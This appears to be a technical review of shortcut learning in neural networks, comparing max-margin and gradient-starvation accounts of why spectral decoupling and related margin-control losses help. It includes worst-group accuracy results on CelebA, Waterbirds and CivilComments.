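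### Why the largest margin can favour the shortcut

If the stable feature contributes a to the margin and the shortcut contributes b, an example's margin is a + b plus a noise term when the shortcut is right, and a − b plus a noise term when it is wrong. Using only the stable feature, with a = 1, gives every example a margin of 1, and the squared weights sum to 1.

The shortcut needs a smaller sum of squared weights. With B = 10, a weight of 0.1 gives b = 1 and adds 0.01 to the sum. The exceptions then have a margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2 to each of their margins. With many noise inputs, the model can do this separately for each exception, because the noise in one example is nearly perpendicular to the noise in any other. Memorising one exception adds about 4/d to the sum, and memorising k adds about 4k/d. The table shows the sums for 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, ignoring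 the small overlaps between examples.

| Classifier | Stable part a | Shortcut part b | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut, with exceptions memorised | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Cheapest mixture | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The last row is the max-margin classifier, so ordinary training heads towards it. More training would not remove the shortcut.

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues gives the conditions for this. It applies when the number of training examples, n, is large and fewer than n/10 of them are exceptions. If d is at least C₁·k·log(3n) and B is above C₂·√(d/k), for constants C₁ and C₂, then b is larger than a in the max-margin classifier with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. The proof gives a lower limit on the squared weights of any classifier that uses the stable feature at least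 as much as the shortcut. It then constructs a classifier that uses the shortcut and the exceptions' noise, and whose squared weights are below that limit.

Weight decay does not solve the problem, since it penalises the same sum of squared weights. In a run with 800 inputs, very slight weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50%, but stronger weight decay made accuracy lower than it was without any.

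### Does the theorem explain the demonstration?

The formula in the proof gives a C₁ of about 5.6 million. With 1,000 examples and 100 exceptions, the theorem therefore applies only to models with more than about 4.5 billion inputs, and the demonstration had 300. Puli and colleagues also derive a corollary for models with fewer inputs than training examples. With the same constants, it applies with even one exception only if there are more than 100 million examples. The constants are this large partly because the two limits in the proof differ by only about 10%, which leaves little room for chance variation.

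Proofs often have loose constants, so the max-margin classifier might still favour the shortcut in much smaller problems. We can estimate when it does. If the shortcut and the noise cannot separate the training examples without the stable feature, then the max-margin classifier uses the stable feature alone. If they can, it uses a mixture. A standard large-sample approximation gives these values for 1,000 examples, 100 exceptions and B = 10:

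| Inputs d | Stable part a | Shortcut part b | Accuracy on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | over 99% |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 85% |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 45% |

The shortcut becomes the larger part at about 750 inputs. This supports the general claim that a max-margin classifier can rely more on the shortcut even when there are fewer inputs than examples. At 800 inputs, overall test accuracy would be about 51%, close to what Puli and colleagues found with slight weight decay.

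At 300 inputs, though, the max-margin classifier would get nearly every test example right. The trained model got fewer than 40% right, so it was still far from the max-margin classifier after 50,000 passes through the data. Its failure must have come from the path training took. The model probably learned the shortcut and the noise first, and by the time the loss was 10⁻⁹, there was almost no gradient left to change what it had learned. This explanation is closer to the starvation account than to the one the demonstration was meant to support.

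The choice of optimiser could also matter, because the theorem measures the size of the weights by their sum of squares. Adam, which Puli and colleagues used for their image experiments, may follow a different rule. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites later work that doubts whether an earlier proof for Adam describes its behaviour in practice. *Watch Your Step* (2026) argues that the solution Adam tends toward depends on its learning rate schedule. It also notes that sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam that ignores the size of each gradient, tends toward a large margin relative to the largest single weight. In this task, such a rule would let the model use noise without any large weight, by spreading it over hundreds of small ones, and would let the shortcut contribute up to ten times as much as the stable feature. But *The Rich and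 the Simple* reported that Adam did better than gradient descent on several datasets with shortcuts, so this reasoning may not apply to real images.

### Equal margins leave only the stable feature

A classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove the converse for the linear task in their Theorem 2. If there are fewer inputs than training examples and every training example has the same positive margin, then with probability 1 the classifier uses only the stable feature.

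The noise rules out every other classifier. Without noise, equal margins would require a + b = a − b, so b would have to be zero. With noise, the noise weights could offset the difference of 2b between the two groups, but there are only d − 2 of them, and they would have to hit an exact target on all n examples. Once the weights are set to fit some of the examples, the noise in the remaining ones is independent of those weights, so the probability that they also fit exactly is zero. The max-margin classifier avoids this difficulty because its margins only have to be at least 1.

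The SD loss on each example is lowest at the preferred margin. In this task, a classifier that uses the stable feature can give every example exactly that margin, so no other classifier has a lower total loss, and Theorem 2 implies that no other classifier matches it. This is true for every positive penalty weight. The loss is convex in the classifier's weights, so gradient descent with a suitable step size will reach the minimum if run long enough. In the 300-input experiment, SD reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data.

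This guarantee is stronger than the linearised theory's because it identifies the feature the model ends up using and covers new inputs as well as the training examples.

### Three related losses

If equal margins are what matters, other losses with a preferred margin should work too. Puli and colleagues call the whole family *margin control*, count SD as a member, and add three of their own:

- *σ-damp* multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies cross-entropy. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T, where T is a constant the user chooses.
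- *σ-stitch* is ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u and its mirror image beyond it, so overshooting u costs as much as falling short by the same amount.
- *Marg-log* adds λ·log(1 + f²) to cross-entropy, a penalty that grows much more slowly than SD's when the logit is large.

All of the margin-control methods beat ordinary training on the linear task. They also beat it on a two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs each. With ordinary training, the network's test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 passes through the data, while margin control reached 100%. The network has 200 hidden units and around 20,000 parameters, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover it.

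Three differently shaped losses succeed, which suggests that the squared penalty isn't special. Their success is weaker evidence against the starvation account, because the linearised theory gives no reason to prefer the squared penalty either.

### The objection to the starvation theorem

Puli and colleagues object that their task violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem. The assumption, from Lemma 1 of *Gradient Starvation*, is that the matrix U is close to the identity, which would make different examples nearly perpendicular to one another.

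In the linear task, the matrix Φ is the table of inputs, and examples with the same label and shortcut value overlap substantially. The inner product of two such examples is B² + 1, or 101, plus a noise term typically around 17 in size, while the squared length of a single example is about 400.

The starvation theorem therefore doesn't cover this task, but starvation may still occur, because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions for it. A direct test is to strengthen the shortcut and see whether the final model uses the stable feature less. In the example with 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, strengthening the shortcut by raising B from 1 to 10 lowers the stable part of the max-margin classifier from about 0.51 to 0.05. This is gradient starvation if we treat the shortcut and the stable feature as the two features in the formal definition.

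The two papers overlap because they describe the same final model when weight decay is very small. *Gradient Starvation* defines starvation at the optimum of cross-entropy with weight decay, and the direction of that optimum approaches the max-margin classifier as weight decay shrinks. *Gradient Starvation* describes this model by how its features compete, while the other paper describes it by the size of its weights.

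### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts predict that SD will help and that training will end with equal margins, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the linearised theory, the network is flexible enough to fit any set of margins, so equal margins don't identify the stable feature. In the linear task, the model has fewer inputs than examples, and equal margins are possible only because one feature, the stable one, determines every label, so equal margins do identify it.

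The accounts differ more clearly on what happens with longer training. If a faded signal is the only problem, an ordinary model might still learn the stable feature, though very slowly, but if the max-margin classifier itself relies on the shortcut, longer training won't help. According to the estimates above, the linear task can show either behaviour, depending on the number of noise inputs. Comparing long runs at 300 and 800 noise inputs would be a useful test.

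The two accounts also differ over which examples lead the model to rely on the shortcut. In the informal starvation story, they are the examples on which the shortcut is right, where the stable feature gets little signal, whereas the max-margin account depends on the exceptions, which would force the model to use the stable feature if it couldn't memorise them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) combines these ideas. Pezeshki, the first author of *Gradient Starvation*, is also a joint first author of this paper, and its main example adapts the linear task of Puli and colleagues.

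In that example, the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the stable feature. Without noise inputs, the model learned the shortcut first but later shifted to the stable feature, and it classified new exceptions correctly. With noise inputs, it memorised the exceptions and never shifted. Bayat and colleagues conclude that after memorisation, training no longer pushes the model to learn the stable feature. The training signal still runs out, as in the starvation account, but learning the shortcut removes it only on typical examples, and memorising the exceptions through the noise inputs removes the rest.

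They prove a version of this for linear models with weak weight decay. The theorem applies in the limit of very many examples, and its condition that the number of noise inputs be much larger than log n is not a reliable guide for smaller datasets. In an experiment by Puli and colleagues with 1,000 examples and 200 inputs, ordinary training reached 100% test accuracy, although the model still gave the shortcut some weight.

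There is also some evidence of memorisation in real images. Bayat and colleagues studied a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds in which most birds appear against a matching background. They estimated how much the network's prediction for each training image depended on training on that image. The dependence was greater for birds on the wrong background, as we would expect if the network had memorised many of these images.

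The two-moon experiment is harder to explain with the max-margin account. A linear max-margin classifier has the largest possible distance between its boundary and the nearest training example. In the linear task, SD reduces this distance whenever the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut, but it increased the distance on the two moons.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the two moons experiment used a neural network. *Watch Your Step* summarises results showing that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent tends towards solutions that meet the basic conditions for a maximum margin relative to the size of the parameters. This margin is not the same as distance in the input space, and meeting those conditions does not guarantee the largest margin overall. Saying that ordinary training maximises the margin therefore explains much less about a network than about a linear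 model, because it no longer determines where the boundary will be.

### When no feature determines the label

Theorem 2 requires a stable feature that predicts the label correctly on every training example. Coloured MNIST has no such feature because its labels are noisy, so equal margins can't explain why SD favoured shape over colour there.

Puli and colleagues suggest studying a weaker condition, in which the stable feature may leave some uncertainty about the label but nothing else in the input reduces that uncertainty. Coloured MNIST fails this condition too, because colour depends on the label after the random flips and so carries information about which labels were flipped.

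Their own main example, hair colour in CelebA, is also imperfect. They removed the shortcut by training a network with σ-damp on a subset in which all combinations of hair colour and gender were equally common. Its worst-group accuracy was 89%, and its errors included many pictures of blond people labelled as not blond. Margin control still improved on ordinary training on the full dataset, so it must help there even though Theorem 2 doesn't cover that case.

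Even with perfect labels, the theorem does not apply to most modern networks, which have more parameters than training examples and can reach equal margins in many ways. Lim and colleagues argue that the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcuts, because shortcuts can persist even when a penalty controls the margins.

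## Can a shortcut still dominate when all margins are equal?

A shortcut can still dominate in a linear model with more parameters than training examples, because training may reach an equal-margin solution that relies mainly on the shortcut. A shortcut can also dominate under spectral decoupling when the data don't allow equal margins, which is the case Lim and colleagues analyse.

### Large clusters make strong features

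Their theory is about a linear network trained on unlimited data that falls into clusters. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, scattered evenly around a centre μ_k. In a dataset of birds, most waterbirds would belong to a cluster with water in the background and most landbirds to a cluster with land. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water would form two much smaller clusters.

In the linearised theory, the square of a feature's strength is proportional to an eigenvalue of the kernel, and this eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns the feature. Proposition 3.1 gives the eigenvalue of each feature direction v:

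eigenvalue = σ² + Σ π_k·(μ_k·v)²,

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters. Directions that point towards large or distant clusters therefore have large eigenvalues. A shortcut creates such clusters, because most of the examples share it.

The formula also explains why exceptions are hard to learn. A landbird in front of water looks much like a waterbird in front of water, so their cluster centres are close together. The direction that separates them is therefore nearly perpendicular to both centres and has a small eigenvalue.

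### Why the shortcut keeps its influence

Proposition 3.2 shows that the slower directions may never catch up, even at the optimum for squared error, so faster learning in some directions can do lasting harm.

Take four clusters in a plane, each centred one unit from the origin. The two on the horizontal axis hold 90% of the examples, and the two on the vertical axis hold 10%. On each axis, one cluster belongs to each class. A linear model gives the horizontal direction a weight w₁ and the vertical direction a weight w₂, and its expected squared error is

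0.9·(1 − w₁)² + 0.1·(1 − w₂)² + σ²·(w₁² + w₂²).

The last term comes from the scatter within the clusters, which the weights carry through to the output. Like weight decay, it penalizes both weights. The horizontal weight improves the fit on 90% of the examples and the vertical weight on only 10%, so the best weights are 0.9/(0.9 + σ²) and 0.1/(0.1 + σ²), respectively.

| Variance within clusters σ² | Horizontal weight | Vertical weight |
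|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

With no scatter, the cluster sizes make no difference. With a variance of 0.1, a new point whose horizontal and vertical positions indicate opposite classes equally strongly gets a logit of 0.4 in favour of the class indicated by its horizontal position. More training would not change this, because these weights already minimise the loss. The result also does not depend on the network being very wide, because it describes the best linear function rather than how training reaches it.

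Lim and colleagues checked this with a two-layer nonlinear network on four clusters whose centres were equally far from the origin. When the clusters were tight, changing their sizes did not move the decision boundary. When they were spread out, the boundary tilted in favour of the larger pair.

The scatter within clusters may also explain an apparent disagreement with earlier work. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) found that linear models were relatively unbiased towards easily learned features, and that adding one hidden layer introduced a bias. Its theory assumed tight clusters, which Lim and colleagues consider a risky assumption for real images because images vary a good deal within each cluster.

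### A heavy penalty turns into squared error

Corollary 3.3 connects this result to SD. As the penalty weight λ grows, all the logits shrink towards zero and the training signal on every example approaches 1/2. The weight on each direction approaches 1/(2λ) times its squared-error weight. Dividing all the weights by the same number does not move the decision boundary, so in the limit SD makes the same decisions as squared-error training. Adding the SD penalty to squared error changes only the scale of the outputs.

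In a second four-cluster experiment, Lim and colleagues trained the two-layer network with squared error and with cross-entropy, each with and without the SD penalty, at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0. The penalty moved only the cross-entropy boundary, which matched the squared-error one at λ = 1.0. The boundaries match well before λ approaches infinity because the preferred margin at λ = 1.0 is only about 0.4, and cross-entropy is almost exactly quadratic at margins that small.

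The clusters support the view of Lim and colleagues that large margins are not the only cause of shortcuts, since squared error does not reward large margins and still favours the larger pair. But the corollary shows only that heavily penalised SD inherits the squared-error solution. Whether that solution uses the shortcut depends on the data. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, which has fewer inputs than examples, the stable feature alone brings the squared error to zero, so squared-error training does not use the shortcut, and neither does SD.

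The two results are compatible because the stable feature in that task has no scatter. In the scattered clusters, every direction is noisy, so no linear classifier has equal margins and the equal-margin theorem does not apply. SD can only make the margins as even as the data allow, and the loss is lowest when it prioritizes the large clusters.

### Results on real images

An appendix reports SD runs with λ = 0.1 on Waterbirds and CelebA, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. To measure reliance on the shortcut, Lim and colleagues defined a second set of labels by hand. Under these "shortcut labels", only waterbirds in front of water count as waterbirds in Waterbirds, and only blonde women count as blond in CelebA.

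| Test images | Agreement with shortcut labels | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 83% | about 82% |
| CelebA | about 95.3% | about 95.1% |

The figures were about the same for cross-entropy, squared error and SD. Lim and colleagues read them as evidence that the shortcut dominated the output under all three losses.

This is weak evidence. They chose the shortcut label for each group by checking what the network predicted for most of that group's test images, which gave the shortcut labels some built-in advantage. In Waterbirds, the shortcut and true labels differ only for waterbirds in front of land, and the network classified 47% of those images as waterbirds. If it had classified just over half of them that way, the shortcut labels would have been identical to the true ones. In CelebA, the labels differ only for blond men, and the network classified 40% of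 them as blond. The average accuracies also don't show whether SD helped these small groups.

The runs suggest that a plain penalty is not enough to make a visible difference. Lim and colleagues report a single penalty weight and no separate targets for the two classes, while Puli and colleagues tuned such targets for the same datasets. A version of coloured MNIST gave a similar result. Colour matched the class for 95% of the training digits, and no labels were flipped. A small network reached about 92% on test images with each of the three losses, compared with over 98% when trained on ordinary digits. The network had clearly learned a lot about shape, but SD did not close the six-point gap.

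Lim and colleagues also compared how closely each set of labels aligned with the strongest kernel features. After 1,000 training steps with SD, the shortcut labels scored 0.018 higher on Waterbirds and 0.016 higher on CelebA, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gaps are small partly because the two sets of labels agree on about 99% of the training images.

The measure can miss the influence of a feature that matters later in training. Lim and colleagues found this when they trained a network from random weights on Waterbirds images with smaller birds. The network first learned to call everything a landbird, because most training images show landbirds. This majority-class shortcut hid the influence of the background, which later came to matter more. Lim and colleagues list this among the limits of their work, along with their eigenvalue result's assumptions of a linear network, idealised clusters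 and infinite width. They add that moving a cluster further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so a kernel's eigenvalues alone may not show which feature will dominate after training.

### Many solutions have equal margins

When a model has more parameters than training examples, the SD loss is the same for all equal-margin solutions, so something other than the loss must determine which one the model learns.

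A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero reaches the equal-margin solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights never gain a component perpendicular to all of those inputs. Such a component would increase this sum without changing any training margin.

We can work this out for the linear task with 1,000 training examples, 100 of them exceptions, a shortcut of size B = 10, and 2,000 noise inputs. Scale the weights so that every margin is 1, and let a and b be the parts of the margin that come from the stable feature and the shortcut. The noise has to supply the remainder, which is 1 − a − b on a typical example and 1 − a + b on an exception. If we treat the noise vectors as perpendicular, each with a squared length of 2,000, then supplying an amount r on one example adds r²/2,000 to the sum of squared weights.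 The total is

a² + b²/100 + [900·(1 − a − b)² + 100·(1 − a + b)²]/2,000.

This is smallest at a = 0.16 and b = 0.66. Memorised noise brings every training margin up to 1 by adding 0.18 on typical examples and 1.50 on exceptions. The squared weights sum to 0.16, against 1 for the classifier that uses only the stable feature. Both classifiers give every training example the same margin, but training produces the one that relies on the shortcut. The memorised noise does not help on a new exception, so the average margin there is 0.16 − 0.66 = −0.50.

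Treating the noise vectors as perpendicular makes memorising look easier than it is, because the small overlaps among a thousand of them add up. A standard result for random matrices corrects for this by replacing the 2,000 in the denominator with about 1,000, the number of noise inputs minus the number of examples. The shortcut's part then falls to 0.58 and the stable part rises to 0.27. The table applies this correction for different numbers of noise inputs and compares the result with an estimate for the max-margin classifier, which ordinary training approaches if it runs long enough.

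| Noise inputs | Equal margins: stable part | Equal margins: shortcut part | Equal margins: accuracy on new exceptions | Max-margin: accuracy on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 85% |
| 1,100 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 93% | 28% |
| 1,500 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 47% | 17% |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 24% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 1% | 1% |

Equal margins therefore don't stop helping as soon as the model has more inputs than examples. At 1,100 noise inputs, SD would still do far better than the max-margin classifier. The advantage shrinks as more noise inputs are added, and at 5,000 both classifiers are wrong on nearly every new exception. With that much noise, about three quarters of the training examples have exactly the max-margin classifier's minimum margin. The rest exceed it by about a sixth on average, so the two classifiers are not very different.

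Adding parameters has much the same effect here as a preference for small weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) cites detailed studies of a related equivalence between models with very many random features and linear models with an explicit penalty.

Squared-error training from zero also ends at the smallest-weight solution with equal margins, but its margins are 1 instead of the preferred margin, so one solution is a multiple of the other. In a linear model with enough parameters to fit every example, SD and squared error therefore lead to identical decisions on every input, whatever the penalty weight. If SD does better than squared error in a deep network, the cause must be something this model leaves out, such as features that change during training, a different optimiser, or early stopping.

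### The reply from experiments

Puli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and respond with experimental evidence. In all their image and text experiments, they used weight decay to train models with more parameters than examples. Margin control beat ordinary training on every dataset. They take this to suggest that using a penalty on the weights to choose among equal-margin classifiers works better than using it to choose a max-margin classifier.

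They also found that margin control depended less on the other training settings. On CelebA they tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Ordinary training exceeded 60% accuracy on its worst group with only two of them, while every margin-control method exceeded 70% with all eight. The comparison somewhat favours margin control, because they used group labels to tune each method's own settings for every combination, and ordinary training has no such settings to tune.

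These results are good evidence that the penalty can help large networks, but they don't explain how the network ends up at a good solution. Weight decay is an unlikely explanation, since a preference for small weights selects the shortcut in the worked example.

Pretraining may be part of the answer. Puli and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet or, for the comments, on a large body of text. Such a network may represent the stable feature as strongly as the shortcut. In the example with 2,000 noise inputs, if we raise the size of the stable feature from 1 to 10 to match the shortcut, the smallest equal-margin solution takes 0.97 of its margin from the stable feature and 0.02 from the shortcut. The dogs-and-cats experiment of Lim and colleagues also supports this explanation, because predictions followed colour more than species when the network was trained from random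 weights, but species more than colour when it was pretrained. However, a stronger stable feature would also fix the max-margin classifier, so pretraining alone does not explain the gap between SD and ordinary training.

Feature strengths matter again here, even though SD makes the network's responses on the training examples independent of them. They affect how large the weights must be to use each feature, and hence which of the many equal-margin solutions training reaches.

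### Changing the features instead of the outputs

Another approach is to even out the strengths themselves. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) does this in contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. Usually, the network learns to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. A separate classifier can later use these representations.

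The covariance matrix of the representations records how much they vary in each direction, and its eigenvalues play a role similar to that of squared feature strengths. Ghanooni and colleagues found that networks which fail because of a shortcut rely on a few dominant directions early in training. Their penalty pushes the eigenvalues towards equality, which spreads the representation over more directions. It improved robustness with two common training methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. In an earlier workshop paper, *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, the group reported that shortcuts tend to occupy the dominant directions first and leave little room for other features.

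Park (2024), in *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, found that shortcuts in the training data reduced the number of directions that a network's representations effectively used. Deliberately making the representations more redundant quickly lowered accuracy on examples that went against the shortcut.

The two approaches are easy to confuse because of the word "spectral". SD penalises the logit, a single number per example, which the network can produce from any features. The contrastive penalty is computed without logits or labels and acts on the features that a later classifier will use.

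The linear task shows why this could matter. Suppose we transform the inputs so that every direction has the same variance across the whole population, and then train with SD from zero. With 2,000 noise inputs, half the margin of the smallest equal-margin solution comes from the stable feature, half from memorised noise and none from the shortcut. Accuracy on new exceptions rises from 24% to 84%. Accuracy on new typical examples falls from 97% to 84%, because the model no longer uses the shortcut, which is right on those examples.

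This calculation needs the true covariance of the inputs and again assumes that the stable feature is always right. With about 2,000 inputs, 1,000 examples are too few to determine the covariance, and a real network has to estimate it while its features are still changing. Flattening would also strengthen weak directions that carry only noise, whereas all the noise in this task already has the same variance as the stable feature.

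## How much does the penalty help on benchmarks with known shortcuts?

On standard tests with faces, birds and online comments, spectral decoupling (SD) raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by about 7 to 13 percentage points over a tuned ordinary network. The first published gain was 43 points, mostly because the ordinary network in that comparison did so badly. Both sets of results come from versions of SD with separate settings for each class, so some of the gain may come from predicting the rarer class more often rather than from relying less on the shortcut.

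### The three benchmarks

In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity is blond, and gender is the shortcut. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) counts 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men among about 163,000 training faces.

Waterbirds places pictures of birds on photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the shortcut because it usually matches the type of bird. About 1,100 training images show waterbirds on water and only 56 show them on land, while about 3,500 show landbirds on land and only 184 show them on water.

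In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic identities. Combining the two labels with eight types of mention gives 16 groups.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of shortcut use on such data. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training faces, so a network could misclassify all of them and still score 99% on a similar mix of faces. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy.

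### The original CelebA result

*Gradient Starvation* reports these figures for CelebA, averaged over ten runs with ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| SD | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Learning from Failure | not given | 81.24% |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it needs a group label for every training image. Learning from Failure doesn't need these labels but trains two networks at once.

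SD more than doubled worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by 3 points. If the test faces have the same mix as the training faces and blond men are the worst group for both networks, the network trained with SD misclassified about nine more people from the other groups for each additional blond man it classified correctly. Group DRO similarly raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy.

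SD did use some group information. *Gradient Starvation* chose the two penalty weights (0.088 and 0.012) and two targets (0.44 and 2.5) that gave the best worst-group performance, which can't be measured without group labels. SD avoids labelling the whole training set, but someone still has to identify the shortcut and label enough images to tune the method.

The paper describes a search over SD's four hyperparameters but none over ERM's learning rate or weight decay, and this difference matters a great deal.

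### A better-tuned baseline

Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every method, including ERM. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the images and BERT, a small language model from 2018, for the comments. The table gives the worst-group accuracies they got when they chose the settings using group labels on a validation set. Each figure is the mean of only two runs, followed by the standard deviation.

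| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 2.4 | 72.8 ± 9.4 | 60.1 ± 0.4 |
| SD | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 81.4 ± 2.5 | 69.9 ± 1.1 |
| Marg-log | 78.2 ± 1.9 | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 68.4 ± 1.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 ± 1.1 | 79.4 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 0.4 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 ± 3.4 | 81.1 ± 2.2 | 67.8 ± 2.8 |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 4.0 | 75.2 ± 4.6 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 ± 1.8 | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.2 |

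On CelebA, SD scored about the same as in the original paper, but ERM scored 32 points higher than it had there, so SD's advantage fell from 43 points to 9. SD removed between a quarter and a third of ERM's worst-group errors on each of the three datasets, compared with 72% in the original CelebA experiment.

The CelebA gain is the least certain of the three. The two ordinary (ERM) runs had a mean of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so one of them must have scored about 79% or 82%, depending on which formula for the standard deviation the researchers used. That is about as good as a typical SD run. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, both SD runs beat both ERM runs by at least 5 points.

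The small groups add further noise. The CelebA validation set has only 182 blond men, so an accuracy of 80% on them has a standard error of 3 points. Methods tested on the same images share some of this error, but a difference of one or two points is still very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Puli and colleagues also tried more settings for SD than for ERM. For the images, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay for ERM, and the same eight with up to 12 pairs of targets for SD. They chose the settings using validation images, not the test set, which limits how much luck could have inflated SD's score.

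*Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Correct-n-Contrast* (CNC) uses the first network to guess which group each example belongs to, then trains the second to represent examples with the same label similarly, even if their guessed groups differ. SD clearly beat both on Waterbirds, but only matched CNC on CelebA and JTT on CivilComments. CNC's Waterbirds score is lower than the one its developers published. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large weight decay the developers chose for the first network, which made it rely heavily on the background.

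SD also trains faster than JTT and CNC. One pass through CelebA took about 20 minutes with SD or ERM, compared with an average of 80 minutes with JTT and 180 with CNC.

The other three margin-control losses did about as well as SD. Marg-log has the highest mean on CelebA and SD has the highest on Waterbirds, but most of the gaps are small given only two runs per loss. The results are good evidence for discouraging large margins in general but weak evidence for using a squared penalty to do it.

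### Tuning without group labels

People who don't know about a shortcut can't use it to label groups. Puli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, choosing settings by label-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 57.5 ± 5.8 | 60.7 ± 1.5 |
| SD | 78.7 ± 1.4 | 70.3 ± 0.3 | 67.8 ± 1.3 |
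| Marg-log | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 74.2 ± 1.4 | 66.8 ± 0.2 |
| σ-damp | 74.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.3 | 65.6 ± 0.2 |
| σ-stitch | 74.5 ± 1.2 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 1.0 |
| JTT | 71.7 ± 4.0 | 53.3 ± 3.3 | 53.4 ± 2.1 |
| CNC | 60.0 ± 8.0 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 61.4 ± 1.9 |

SD still beat ERM on all three datasets, by 13 points on CelebA, 10 on Waterbirds and 7 on CivilComments. JTT did worse than ERM on two of them, and CNC did worse on one. The strongest practical argument for SD and its relatives is probably that they help even when nobody has labelled the groups.

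But on CelebA, using group labels to tune ERM raised its worst-group accuracy by 15 points, slightly more than SD gained without them. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) similarly found, across several methods, that group information matters more for choosing a model than for training it. Pezeshki, the first author of *Gradient Starvation*, co-wrote the paper.

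Group labels made much less difference on Waterbirds, probably because of how its validation set is built. In the standard version, half of each type of bird appears on each background, so waterbirds on land count for a quarter of the label-balanced score. Classifying another 10% of them correctly raises the score by 2.5 points, while the same improvement for blond men on CelebA raises it by only 0.3 points. Tuning on Waterbirds without group labels therefore still favors networks that ignore the background.

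A harder test would use a validation set with the same skew as the training data, which is what a user who didn't suspect a shortcut would have. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* uses a version of Waterbirds with this skew, where 13 of the 1,199 validation images show waterbirds on land. In Puli and colleagues' results, CelebA is closest to this situation, and SD lost the most on it when group labels were unavailable, falling from 81.4% to 70.3%.

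The penalty weights in earlier studies vary too much for a user to simply copy one. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) lists a weight of 10 for both classes on CelebA, over 100 times the larger of the two weights in *Gradient Starvation*. It lists 0.001 for its other two datasets. Different ways of averaging the penalty may explain some of this spread.

### How much of the gain comes from the rarer class?

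In all three datasets, more than three quarters of the training examples belong to one class. Puli and colleagues worried that forcing equal margins on such data would make a network fit the common class first and perhaps predict that class for every example. They therefore gave each class its own settings, as *Gradient Starvation* had done.

Such settings can lower the threshold for predicting the rarer class. For SD, Puli and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 0.1 and searched over targets of −1, 0 or 1 for the negative class and 1 to 3 for the positive class. If the targets apply to a single logit, as in the formula given earlier, the threshold for predicting the positive class is 0.50 for one pair of targets and lower for all the others, down to 0.21. For σ-stitch, they searched only settings that put the threshold at 0.33 or below, and ERM had no comparable setting.

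The tuned values in *Gradient Starvation* barely move the ideal threshold, but they could still favour blond predictions in a real network because they pull the margins towards about 4.0 for blond people and 1.6 for everyone else. If the logit rose evenly between a typical non-blond face and a typical blond one, the network would start predicting "blond" 29% of the way along, compared with halfway if the margins were equal.

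The ResNet-18 that Lim and colleagues trained on CelebA with ordinary cross-entropy recognised only 40% of blond men, but it was right on 83% of blond women and about 99% of non-blond people. The shortcut is no obstacle to classifying blond women correctly, yet the network's accuracy on them was still 16 points lower than on non-blond people. Some of its errors on blond men therefore come from a general tendency to predict "non-blond".

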